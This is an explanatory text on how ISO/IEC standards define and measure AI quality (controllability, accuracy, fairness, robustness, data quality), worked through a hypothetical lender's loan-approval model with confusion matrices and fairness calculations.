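An organisation that sets its own measures under ISO/IEC 42001 first has to know which properties it could measure. ISO/IEC 25059 provides a list. According to ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), the unchanged European adoption of the 2023 edition, the list gives people common terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating quality, and lets an organisation check whether its stated requirements are complete. The lender might find from the list that it has specified how accurate its loan model should be, but not whether staff should be able to stop a wrong decision.

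A quality model only names and categorizes properties. The lender still needs a method to measure each property and a target to compare the result with before making a decision.

### What the model inherits and what it adds

ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software products, and adopts its characteristics and sub-characteristics. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 has eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. Reliability, for example, includes availability and fault tolerance, which matter for a loan model just as they do for a payroll program.

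The draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), explains that the general model is not enough because AI systems can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation. Both editions therefore add the five sub-characteristics below. The meanings paraphrase the draft, and the questions are the lender's.

| Sub-characteristic | Part of | Meaning | Question for the lender |
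|---|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | How accurately the system can learn from data or its own earlier actions and use this in later predictions | Does the loan model keep up when applicants' incomes change? |
| User controllability | Usability | How far a user can intervene appropriately and in time | Can a case officer override a refusal? |
| Transparency | Usability | How far appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | Do applicants learn which data the model used? |
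| Robustness | Reliability | How far the system keeps its level of correctness under any circumstances | Does the model still decide well when part of the form is blank? |
| Intervenability | Security | How far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard | Can IT staff halt all automatic refusals after a faulty update? |

User controllability and intervenability overlap, but an organisation can have one without the other. For example, the lender's officers may be able to reverse individual refusals even though nobody can stop the model.

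The AI quality model also has a revised note on functional correctness, which is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. The note states that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. A wrong sum in a payroll program is a defect to repair, but a loan model will always misjudge some applicants, so the lender has to measure how often this happens and set a limit.

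### Product quality and quality in use

Product quality concerns the system itself, and quality in use concerns what happens when particular people use it in a particular setting. The quality-in-use model of the 2023 edition covers effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage. For AI, it adds transparency and societal and ethical risk mitigation as sub-characteristics. Societal and ethical risk mitigation is much harder to measure than the rest.

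The lender can test product quality on a test computer, for example by checking that its override function responds within two seconds. It needs a measure of quality in use to find out whether officers use the function, since an officer with 80 cases to finish by five o'clock may never do so. Transparency appears in both models for a similar reason, because a refusal letter can contain all the right information and still confuse the person who receives it.

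Product measures are usually cheaper, and a developer can take them before release. The assistant's supplier could report them to the lender, but the supplier cannot know how well the assistant works for the lender's applicants, so the lender will have to measure that itself.

### The draft second edition

The draft follows the 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 25010, which replaces usability with "interaction capability" and portability with "flexibility", and adds safety as a ninth characteristic. Performance efficiency gains environmental sustainability as a sub-characteristic.

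The draft also adds a third model, for AI services, which includes traceability, service adaptability and customizability. This model could help the lender with its assistant, which it buys as a service. Traceability here means that the service's outcomes can be traced to or from users' needs. A service can lack this even if its supplier keeps perfect logs, so the lender should ask what a supplier means by "traceability".

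National bodies voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June, ISO/IEC's project page still listed its stage as "close of voting". By September, the software-architecture site arc42 described it as a final draft in *ISO 25059*, which would mean it had passed the enquiry vote, but ISO had not confirmed this. No second edition had appeared by December 2026, and the catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of July 2027. A contract signed now should therefore refer to the 2023 edition. The enquiry text needed more editing because its note on the word "control" is a copy of the note on social sustainability.

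### From a question to a decision

The draft takes its definition of a measure from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939, the standard on measurement processes. A measure is a variable that gets its value through measurement, and the term covers base measures, derived measures and indicators. These are the middle steps of a process that starts with something a manager needs to know and ends with a decision. Suppose the lender wants its case officers to be able to override a refusal before the letter goes out.

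1. The **information need** is the question behind the measurement: can an officer stop a wrong refusal in time?
2. The **attribute** is the property of the system that the lender will observe, here whether an override takes effect before the letter leaves.
3. A **base measure** comes directly from observing the attribute by a fixed method. Testers make 200 overrides, compare the time of each with the time its letter would have left, and count 194 that took effect soon enough. The lender now has two base measures, 200 and 194.
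4. A **derived measure** combines base measures. Here it is 194 divided by 200, or 97%.
5. An **indicator** compares the result with a target. The lender's target was 99%, so the indicator fails.
6. The **decision** is what the lender does about it. It might find that all six late overrides came just before the evening print run, hold every refusal letter until the next morning and repeat the test.

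The early steps require most of the judgement. If the testers had counted an override as effective once the officer's screen showed "refusal withdrawn", they might have recorded 200 successes even though six letters still went out. The percentage would have been higher, but it would have measured whether the screen changed rather than whether the letters were stopped.

The lender should decide beforehand whether its 99% target refers to the test result or to the true success rate, because two failures in 200 trials would pass under the first reading but not under the second. If the true rate were 99%, six or more failures would occur in fewer than two out of a hundred such tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 200 trials are too few to show that the true rate is at least 99%. Even with no failures, the lender could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about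 98.5%. Establishing 99% at that confidence would take 299 trials without a failure.

### Advice without targets

ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), gives advice on all the sub-characteristics of the 2023 edition. It states no exact measurements or thresholds, on the ground that these depend on the system, so the lender will not find its 99% there. For many properties of ordinary software, it refers readers to ISO/IEC 25023, a 2016 standard on software quality measures, where they have to look for formulas.

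The specification gives more detailed testing advice for some AI-specific properties than for others. It names four things to test in a control function, including how long it takes. For transparency, it recommends that information be open, comprehensive and understandable but proposes no measure. The lender could devise one by asking 50 refused applicants to explain in their own words why they were refused.

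The advice on learnability, an older software property, is more useful than its place in the list suggests. It proposes measuring how many users complete a task, how long they take and how long they need to think about a model's output. It recommends a diverse group of testers because people with a technical background learn faster. If the developers who built the screen made all 200 overrides, the lender has learned little about how well an officer would use it in her first week.

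The planned second edition of ISO/IEC 25058, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is meant to contain a set of quality measures. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at an early stage. The abstract for the new edition mentions no targets.

ISO/IEC 25040 sets out a general process for evaluating software quality. *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024) describes what the standard adds for AI. An evaluator first puts together a "rating module", which records the measures, the operating environment and the methods of measuring and rating for one category of product. The module includes a range of acceptable values, which the evaluator has to supply. The evaluator then takes the measurements, rates each one and may combine the ratings. The result is a pass, a fail or a score.

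For the override, the module would state how the testers counted, what load the computers were under and what result the lender accepts (99% or more). The lender can then repeat the trials under the same conditions on the next version of the letter software and know that a different result comes from the software.

Trenta considers a pass or fail sufficient for technical requirements and certification, and a score better suited to industry and users. The paper offers a formula for an overall score, which comes from Trenta's earlier work:

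Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here M is the result on measure j of characteristic i, B is the best result on record for that measure, and W is the weight of the characteristic. If the lender's best recorded override rate is 98%, its 97% contributes 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, before weighting. The failed override therefore lowers that measure's contribution by about one hundredth, and good results on other measures could easily hide it.

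The formula also gives a slower response a higher score, because M is larger, unless someone inverts the measure first. A characteristic with five measures counts for more than one with a single measure, whatever the weights were meant to achieve. The lender could use a corrected version of the formula to compare rival products, but it should keep a separate pass mark for anything as important as the override.

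A standard can set a target if it fixes enough of the circumstances. Trenta's example is ITU-T F.748.11, a recommendation on AI processors from the International Telecommunication Union. It specifies a model (ResNet-50), an image dataset (ImageNet) and a target accuracy (74.9%). No standard could set such a target for overrides in general, because lenders differ in their software, their staff and how soon they send their letters.

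### What else to measure about the override

The 97% figure covers only one part of controllability. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) gives two conditions for it. The system has to show its state to a controller, who may be a person or another external agent, and it has to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The lender's 200 trials tested only the second condition, so they did not establish whether officers can see which refusals are waiting and why the model made them.

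TS 8200 also recommends that each state of a system last long enough for people to test it and act on it. For the lender, the important state is "refused, letter not yet sent". If that state lasts four minutes, an officer who reads her cases once an hour will usually be too late to override the refusal, even if the override works perfectly.

The table combines these points with the four checks that ISO/IEC recommend in TS 25058. The measures are invented.

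| Aspect | Source | What the lender could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | TS 25058 | Valid overrides that reverse the refusal; invalid ones, such as those from unauthorised staff, that change nothing |
| Duration | TS 25058 | Typical and longest time between the officer's instruction and the withdrawal of the letter |
| Reliability | TS 25058 | Success rate while testers interrupt the network or restart the letter software |
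| Number of operations | TS 25058 | Steps an officer needs to complete an override |
| Observable state | TS 8200 | Share of pending refusals that officers can see with the model's reasons |
| Time in state | TS 8200 | Shortest time between a refusal and its letter |
| Side effects | TS 8200 | Overridden refusals that still reach the applicant's credit file |

Applying TS 8200 requires more thought about what counts as a safe state. TS 8200 gives the example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. It treats this as a failure to operate as specified, but not necessarily as an unsafe state. Yet it defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and a wrongful refusal is an unwanted consequence for the applicant. The example is easier to defend if somebody can still reverse the decision.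 The lender could treat a wrongful refusal as safe while it awaits review and as unsafe once the applicant has been notified.

An override also depends on an officer noticing the mistake. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), a committee draft, points out that people who work with an AI system can become overconfident in it and accept its suggestions by default. Others mistrust it and ignore its suggestions. The lender could mix 100 invented cases with known wrong refusals into the officers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. If they catch 60, and 97% of their overrides take effect in time, only about 58 of the 100 refusals are corrected. Raising the 97% to 99% would correct about one more refusal, so the lender should work on the officers' attention first.

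ISO/IEC is preparing a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring and extends TS 8200. It was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, but no finished edition had appeared by December. Its title and scope indicate that it will provide only guidance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing an *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose part on human oversight is to include requirements.

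### Definitions that resist measurement

The override was fairly easy to measure because the lender could say exactly what counted as success, but robustness is harder. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". A test can show that the loan model fails in one circumstance, but no finite number of tests can cover every circumstance. Two careful laboratories that test different circumstances can report different degrees of robustness for the same model, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between their results.

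As a workable substitute, TS 25058 recommends measuring robustness under normal operating conditions, within a "bounded domain" that the developer describes by clearly defined attributes and that the training data represent. The lender's domain might be applicants aged 18 to 80 with no more than two blank fields on the form. A testable claim would be that, within this domain, blank fields lower the share of correct decisions by at most two percentage points. A supplier that reports robustness should therefore report the domain too. The specification also recommends separate stress tests with rare and abnormal events to find where the system breaks down.

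A different problem with functional adaptability is that more of it can be worse. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that it does not run on a simple scale from bad to good, and that a highly adaptable system can make unhelpful outcomes more likely because of its own earlier choices. The loan model could do this if the lender retrained it every month on the loans it approved. It would adapt quickly, but to data that misrepresents the population because it leaves out the applicants the model refused.

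TS 25058 nevertheless recommends that an AI system have a mechanism for adapting to changes in its data, through continuous learning or automatic retraining. This is questionable as general advice. Trenta notes that manufacturers sell some AI devices "frozen", so that buyers can rely on them to behave as they did in the tests. The lender would do better to measure how each round of retraining affects wrongful refusals than to score adaptability. It can do this using its random sample of applicants whom the model would have refused.

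Other properties have definitions that must be interpreted before anyone can measure them. Transparency depends on what information is "appropriate" and which stakeholders are "relevant". Environmental sustainability is a state in which the ecosystem continues to function for present and future generations, and no loan model can have that property by itself. The lender can usefully measure electricity use per thousand decisions, but it should report that as electricity use rather than as sustainability.

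### Benchmarks that depend on the risk

Once the lender has chosen a measure for each property that matters, it still has to decide how good each result should be and how much to test each system. TR 42106 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a technical report published in July, examines whether these decisions could depend on the system's complexity and context of use.

The report's introduction compares two systems that use estimated disposable income. A simple regression model that a company uses to choose advertisements is low in complexity and impact, while a large neural network that a bank uses to decide on housing loans is high in both. "Differentiated benchmarking" means comparing such systems on different quality characteristics and against different reference values. It aims to spare makers of harmless systems needless work without lowering the trustworthiness of other systems.

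The 2024 committee draft, which may differ from the published text, argues that existing metrics mostly measure functional suitability and neglect characteristics such as reliability, usability and security. Averages can also mislead. A vision system for a driverless car may have a good average across all types of object and still miss pedestrians, who matter more than street signs. Similarly, the lender's 97% would look much worse if all six failures concerned emergency loans.

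Common performance scores also do not account for how much of a model's output people can act on. The draft's example is clinicians who can act on only a limited number of predictions, and the lender's officers have the same limit. If they can review 40 refusals a day, the lender needs to know how many of the 40 it shows them are wrongful.

The ISO/IEC draft examines three cases: a system that recommends training courses, a customer-service chatbot and a system that plans hospital care. In each case, the draft finds that ISO/IEC 42001 leads the organisation to assess and document a problem but does not specify a benchmark for it. For the chatbot, the draft suggests that a useful benchmark might be the average number of prompts needed to recover from a misunderstanding.

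The proposed remedy is a set of "levels of specification". Each level would correspond to a given potential for harm and specify which benchmarks a system's maker should apply to which quality characteristics. The draft concedes that the boundaries between levels could be arbitrary. If makers assigned levels to their own systems, the levels would also have the same weakness as self-chosen targets.

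The idea was far from ready for use in 2024. The draft's sample table for low-risk systems pairs eight quality characteristics with eight kinds of action, such as evaluating the model or checking the integrity of the data. Only five of the 64 cells name a standard, and the row for oversight of decisions is empty.

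## Measuring accuracy, robustness and bias

Most importantly, the lender measures how often its loan model's decisions are right, whether they stay right when the input changes, and whether they are unfair to some groups of applicants more often than to others. ISO and IEC have published methods for measuring each of these, but the lender again has to set its own targets.

Suppose the lender tests the model on 10,000 applicants. Assume for now that the lender knows which of them would repay. An applicant who would repay counts as a positive. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which might differ in sex, age or country of birth.

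| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 5,760 | 1,120 | 6,880 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 640 | 280 | 920 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 480 | 150 | 630 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 1,120 | 450 | 1,570 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix, because it shows which classes a model confuses with each other.

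### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

TS 4213, the specification on classification performance, derives the usual measures from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. India has adopted the specification unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) contains the full text.

| Measure | Definition | Loan model |
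|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions divided by all decisions | 8,450 / 10,000 = 84.5% |
| Precision | True positives divided by everyone the model classified as positive | 6,880 / 7,510 = 91.6% |
| Recall | True positives divided by everyone who really is positive | 6,880 / 7,800 = 88.2% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 13,760 / 15,310 = 89.9% |

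The accuracy of 84.5% has a margin of error, because another 10,000 applicants would give a slightly different result. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The model is only 6.5 points more accurate than a lender that approved everyone, which would be right 78% of the time because 7,800 of the applicants would repay.

The difference looks even smaller in F1. Approving everyone gives a precision of 78%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 87.6%, only 2.3 points below the model's. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the 1,570 defaulters the model refused don't directly raise its score. If the lender counts defaulters as the positives instead, the same decisions have an F1 of 67.0%. For a binary classifier, TS 4213 defines precision, recall and F1 for the positive class, so readers need to know which class that is to interpret the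 score.

The specification recommends against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. In its worked example, a classifier sorts 4,964 samples into three classes and gets 85.9% of them right, although it recognises only 29% of the smallest class. A program that always answered with the largest class would be right 86.7% of the time, but the example doesn't include this comparison.

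Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. Each cut-off gives a different confusion matrix. In another example from TS 4213, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.9 finds 68% of the positives and wrongly accepts 2% of the negatives. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises these figures to 96% and 14%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two rates against each other for every cut-off, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The area is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a cut-off. But only the cut-off the lender uses affects applicants, so the lender should report the four counts for that cut-off.

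### What TS 4213 requires and what it recommends

TS 4213 contains few requirements. An organisation that compares models must test them all on the same data. The test data must not overlap with the training data, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust the settings that control how a model learns. The evaluation environment must not change during the assessment. The organisation must report any use of hardware or software acceleration and take account of the number and distribution of the test samples.

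The lender also has to justify its choice of metric, but only if the model sorts items into three or more classes or attaches several labels to one item. The loan model has two classes, so the lender is not required to explain why it chose accuracy over recall. This is a strange gap, since many of the decisions that matter most to people have two possible outcomes.

The rule against overlap is also narrow, because it only forbids using the same sample in both the training and test data. If Ms Novak applied in March and again in June, the lender could put one application in each set. The model might then recognise her rather than assess her finances. TS 4213 treats this as information leakage and gives the example of a speech classifier that identifies individual speakers. It recommends, but does not require, designing evaluations to prevent such leakage. Leakage can also come from a field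 that will be empty when the model is in use. For example, the number of reminder letters sent to a borrower predicts default very well, but no applicant has received one before getting a loan.

Cross-validation divides a dataset into segments and uses each in turn for testing. Developers usually retrain the model on all the data afterwards, and TS 4213 warns that the cross-validation results give only a rough idea of how this final model performs.

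A lender comparing two versions of its model needs a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. Suppose a new version gets 8,500 of the 10,000 decisions right, 50 more than the old one. The margins of error overlap, but that does not rule out a real improvement, because both versions judged the same applicants. The McNemar test, one of several in TS 4213, uses only the applicants on whom one version was right and the other wrong. The result depends on how many of these there are, even when the accuracy figures are the same. If there are 250 and the new version was right on 150, a difference this large would occur less than twice in a thousand tests if the versions were equally good. If there are 2,000 and the new version was right on 1,025, it would occur about one time in four.

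Testing many versions makes a false positive more likely. If 20 versions are no better than the current model and the lender tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significantly different is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. TS 4213 describes ways to correct for this, but the procedure it calls "Bonferroni correction" is actually Holm's method, which is less strict. A report should therefore specify which of the two the lender used.

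The organisation should report any significance tests it applied, or say that it applied none. There is no similar recommendation to give a margin of error for a single result, which Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require.

The last clause of TS 4213 is a list of what to report, and all of it is advice:

- the source, size and composition of the training and test data, and any efforts to reduce bias in them
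- how the organisation established the correct answers, and how reliable they are
- the numbers of true and false positives at representative cut-offs
- the hardware and software of the test environment
- the time the model needs for a decision, or another measure of computational efficiency

The list includes true and false positives but not false negatives (the lender's 920 wrongful refusals) or results by group. A reader could calculate the false negatives if the lender also reported how many applicants would repay. A lender could apparently meet the reporting requirements with one sentence: "The model was 84.5% accurate on 10,000 applicants, of whom 7,800 would repay, and we used no acceleration." A customer who wants more should make the last clause binding in the contract.

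ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213, has been marked for revision in the catalogue since May 2024, and a full International Standard will replace it. ISO registered the draft, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), on 29 May 2026, and national bodies then received it for enquiry. According to ISO/IEC, the draft specifies methodologies for these tasks, but the abstract mentions no performance levels. Regression means predicting a quantity, such as the sum a borrower will repay, and clustering means grouping similar items without given labels. In Europe, CEN/CENELEC are drafting a separate document on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, which is to contain requirements.

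### Comparing the two groups

The model is correct for 86.0% of group A and 78.5% of group B, a difference that the overall accuracy does not show. To describe such differences, the lender can use ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021). It defines bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated in comparison with others. Every useful loan model is biased by this definition, because it treats likely defaulters differently from likely repayers, so the report concentrates on *unwanted* bias. It leaves fairness undefined because the idea varies with culture, generation and political opinion.

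The report does define fairness metrics, each of which requires some rate to be equal across groups.

| Metric | Rate that has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 78% | 63.5% |
| Equality of opportunity | Approvals among those who would repay | 90% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Approvals among those who would default | 30% | 25% |
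| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two rates | 90% and 30% | 80% and 25% |

The approval rate of group B is 0.81 times that of group A, so the lender could report that its model passes the four-fifths rule, a well-known rule of thumb from US employment practice under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Yet the model refuses 20% of the creditworthy people in group B, twice the 10% refused in group A. Equality of opportunity reveals this difference, which the ratio of approval rates cannot show because it does not account for who would repay.

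Even the pass is doubtful, because with 2,000 people in group B, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.79 to 0.84, which spans the limit. The difference between the rates for creditworthy applicants is much clearer, at 10 ± 2.2 percentage points.

The lender has to know who belongs to group B to calculate these measures. ISO/IEC TR 24027 notes that testers may need demographic data that the developers left out of the model. It also advises testing combinations of characteristics, since a system that treats men and women alike, and immigrants and non-immigrants alike, can still disadvantage immigrant women. Each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group. If only 50 creditworthy applicants have a particular combination, a measured approval rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence.

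### Why the lender cannot equalise everything

A lender might hope to satisfy all the fairness metrics by improving its model. In general it cannot, as their definitions show. Let *r* be the share of a group who would repay, *T* the share of repayers the model approves and *F* the share of defaulters it approves. Then:

approval rate = *rT* + (1 − *r*)*F*

In group A, 80% would repay, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. In group B, 70% would repay, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635.

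If the lender achieves equalized odds by bringing group B to the same *T* and *F* as group A, group B's approval rate rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%, which is still six points below group A's. The gap is always (*T* − *F*) multiplied by the difference in *r*, here 0.6 × 0.1. It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless. Even a perfect model would leave a gap, because it would approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B.

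The lender can satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but only by violating predictive equality. To approve 78% of group B and 90% of its repayers, it would have to approve half of that group's defaulters, compared with 30% in group A. Some of those borrowers would end up with debts they cannot pay.

The calculation also shows that six points of the original 14.5-point gap remain when the model has the same error rates for both groups, and that the other 8.5 come from differences in those rates. The lender has a strong reason to reduce the 8.5 points. Whether it should also address the six depends partly on why group B repays less often, which a confusion matrix cannot show. One possible reason is that employers have long paid the group's members less.

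TR 24027 acknowledges that an organisation cannot always meet every stakeholder's expectation of fairness, and advises it to be open about its priorities. It does not analyse how its fairness metrics conflict, although a reader who tries to satisfy them all will soon find that they do.

### Who decides how much difference is too much

TR 24027 sets no threshold but describes how an organisation can choose the relevant groups and metrics before testing and fix an allowable difference, called the "delta". A system can count as sufficiently fair if the differences are within a "sufficiently small delta". The lender has already limited the difference in refusal rates between equally creditworthy men and women to two points. If it applies the same limit to groups A and B, the model fails by eight points.

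An annex to the report shows how much these choices affect the result. In its first example, loan officers used to refuse 25% of immigrants' applications. The lender agrees in advance to accept a model that meets demographic parity and equality of opportunity within 2%. The first model refuses 20% of immigrants and 10% of other applicants, so it fails. After the lender removes sensitive factors from the training data, the refusal rates are 12% and 10%, and the annex describes the new model as unbiased and ready for use.

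That conclusion is premature. Each group in the example has 100 applicants, so the two-point difference has a margin of error of almost nine points. The new model also approves one of the ten defaulters among non-immigrants and none among immigrants, so it misses predictive equality by ten points. This does not count against the model because the lender had not chosen that metric.

In the second example, a company chooses demographic parity alone, with a limit of 1%. Its model passes because it refuses 30% of both immigrants and non-immigrants. But it refuses 19% of creditworthy immigrants and only 7% of creditworthy non-immigrants. The annex calls the model unbiased by the company's own metric and threshold, though it warns that the company could face accusations of discrimination. A reader who sees only the words "unbiased according to ISO/IEC TR 24027" would not know that the refusal rates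 for creditworthy applicants differ.

TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024), is the companion document on treating bias. Its abstract mentions mitigation techniques for the whole life of a system but no limit on how much bias may remain. The AI Standards Hub, a British website that catalogues standards, describes the techniques as "agnostic of context", so the document is unlikely to set a bias threshold for a specific use such as loans.

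There is no common threshold, even though metrics exist. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications and found that surveys of fairness offered the most developed quantitative criteria of any part of trustworthy AI, but that there were significant barriers to standardising the criteria. India has gone further than ISO. According to *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), India's 2023 telecommunications standard TEC 57050 sets out a way to rate the fairness of AI systems and includes a certification process.

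European rules are likely to matter more to a lender in the EU. According to McCormack and Bendechache, the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document the systems' accuracy for specific persons or groups, which TS 4213 does not require. The European standards bodies are also drafting prEN 18283, whose title includes "measures and requirements for managing bias".

### Reducing the difference

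According to the AI Standards Hub, TS 12791 formalises how TR 24027 classifies biases. It covers classification and regression because most expert contributions to the earlier report were about such systems. TR 24027 groups techniques for reducing bias by where they intervene.

Some techniques for reducing bias change the data. Developers can give more weight to records from an under-represented group or add artificial ones. Others change the training, for example by penalising the model for differences between groups. In an adversarial method, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and developers train the first model to make this prediction difficult.

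A third approach keeps the same model but changes the cut-off for one group. To approve 90% of group B's repayers, the lender has to approve 140 more of them. If six in ten applicants just below the cut-off would repay, it will also approve about 93 more defaulters, raising the share of group B's defaulters it approves from 25% to about 40%. Separate cut-offs also treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

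Deleting group membership from the data is simple but often does little, because other features can reveal the same information. TR 24027 gives examples of these proxies, such as a postcode for race or "Mrs" for gender. It is therefore odd that removing sensitive factors works in the first loan example in its annex.

The lender should probably begin by finding out why the model makes more mistakes about group B. TR 24027 mentions that a feature can be highly informative about one group and much less so about another. If many people in group B have short credit histories, records of their rent payments might help the model tell repayers from defaulters. The lender could then approve more repayers without approving more defaulters, which it cannot do by changing the cut-off. It would have to repeat the whole test afterwards, since reducing one bias can increase another.

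### Robustness

Robustness concerns how a system behaves when its inputs differ from the test data. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks and divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. TR 24029-1 gives an overview, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods. JTC 1's website lists a third part, on statistical methods.

A **statistical** method measures performance on many changed inputs. The lender could delete one field from each of the 10,000 applications and run the model again. If the model now makes 8,300 correct decisions instead of 8,450, accuracy has fallen by 1.5 points, which is within the lender's two-point limit for blank fields. The lender should still check each group separately, because if all 150 extra mistakes are in group B, accuracy for that group has fallen by 7.5 points.

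An **empirical** method relies on trials and people's judgement of the results. For example, loan officers could spend a month entering the strangest real applications they receive and noting which decisions they find absurd. This can uncover problems nobody had thought to simulate, but another group of officers might judge the same decisions differently.

A **formal** method proves something about every input within a set distance of a given one. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision about applicant *x*. The usual claim is:

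*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *ε*

A very small neural network shows how such a proof works. Its first unit doubles the applicant's income and subtracts their debts, and its second subtracts income from debts, all in thousands of euros. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is the first output minus the second, and the lender approves applicants who score 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 40 scores 80.

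If both figures can vary by up to 5, income lies between 55 and 65 and debts between 35 and 45, so the first output is at least 2 × 55 − 45 = 65. The second stays at zero because debts never exceed income. The score therefore cannot fall below 65, and the lender knows without testing further cases that no change of this size leads to a refusal. The same reasoning works for changes of up to 10, but at 11, an applicant with an income of 49 and debts of 51 would score only 45.

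Proofs for real networks follow similar steps through a great many units, and the calculated ranges tend to become too wide. A proof can therefore fail either because some input changes the decision or because the calculation was too coarse to rule one out. A statistical test, by contrast, can find such an input but cannot show that none exists.

Agarwal and Nene describe ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a methodology for evaluating robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to change the result. Proofs are particularly valuable against such attacks because attackers look for the rare inputs that a random sample misses. For example, if a lender has proved that its system would still refuse an applicant after any change of up to €5,000 in her stated income, she cannot gain by overstating it by €4,000.

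But the proof shows only that the decision is stable. If the lender wrongly refused the applicant, it has proved that it would also wrongly refuse everyone similar to her. A model that approves all applicants is perfectly robust in this sense. Stability is also not always desirable, because any model with a cut-off has to treat some similar people differently, and a small rise in income should sometimes turn a refusal into an approval.

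The distance used in a robustness proof needs as much scrutiny as the proof itself. A difference of a few thousand euros is clearly a small change, but there is no obvious distance between "nurse" and "self-employed", or between an income of €30,000 and a blank field. A recession can make people less likely to repay without changing their applications, so the proof would remain valid while the decisions got worse. The proof also doesn't cover the software around the network. If the web form records a monthly income as an annual one, the network receives an input far outside the range the lender checked.

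### The data behind the score

A test score compares a model's decisions with records of the correct answers, so errors in those records make the score less reliable. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), CEN/CENELEC's draft European adoption of the second part, gives its scope as a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting. The fourth part, which CEN/CENELEC are also adopting, covers processes for ensuring data quality, including the labelling of training data.

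Suppose the lender's records mislabel a random 5% of people as repayers or defaulters. Even a perfect model would then score about 95%. A measured accuracy of 84.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 88.3%, a difference more than five times the margin of error. But the mistakes may not be random. If the records treat everyone who once paid late as a defaulter, and the model learned from the same records, it will repeat the mistake and the test will count it as correct. By manually checking a few hundred files, the lender could measure label accuracy and judge how far to trust the model's score.

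Missing records are a bigger problem for lenders. The test above assumed that the lender knew who would repay, but for people the model refuses, its only repayment data comes from the random sample in its measurement plan. Without that sample, it could calculate precision but not recall. If it lends to a random one in ten of the 2,490 people the model refused, and 92 of these 249 people repay, it can estimate that the model wrongly refused between about 770 and 1,070 people. For group B, the sample has only 73 people, and the estimated share of repayers the model refuses is between 15% and 24%. The lender should publish that range, because 20% alone would imply more certainty than the sample supports.

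Overall accuracy also depends on the composition of the data. Group B makes up a fifth of the test set. If the lender opens branches where half of the applicants belong to group B, and the unchanged model performs as before within each group, its overall accuracy will fall to about 82.3%. The age of the records matters as well, since loans from a period of low unemployment may be a poor guide to today's borrowers. ISO/IEC TR 24027 recommends that organisations consider the completeness, accuracy, timeliness and consistency of each data source, and the method of collection.

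### Signs of a misleading result

A result can mislead even when every calculation in it is correct. The table lists common causes and the signs that can help the lender, or a reader of its report, recognise them.

| Cause | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Most cases belong to one class | A constant answer, such as "approve", scores almost as well as the model |
| A flattering choice of positive class | F1 changes sharply when the classes swap places |
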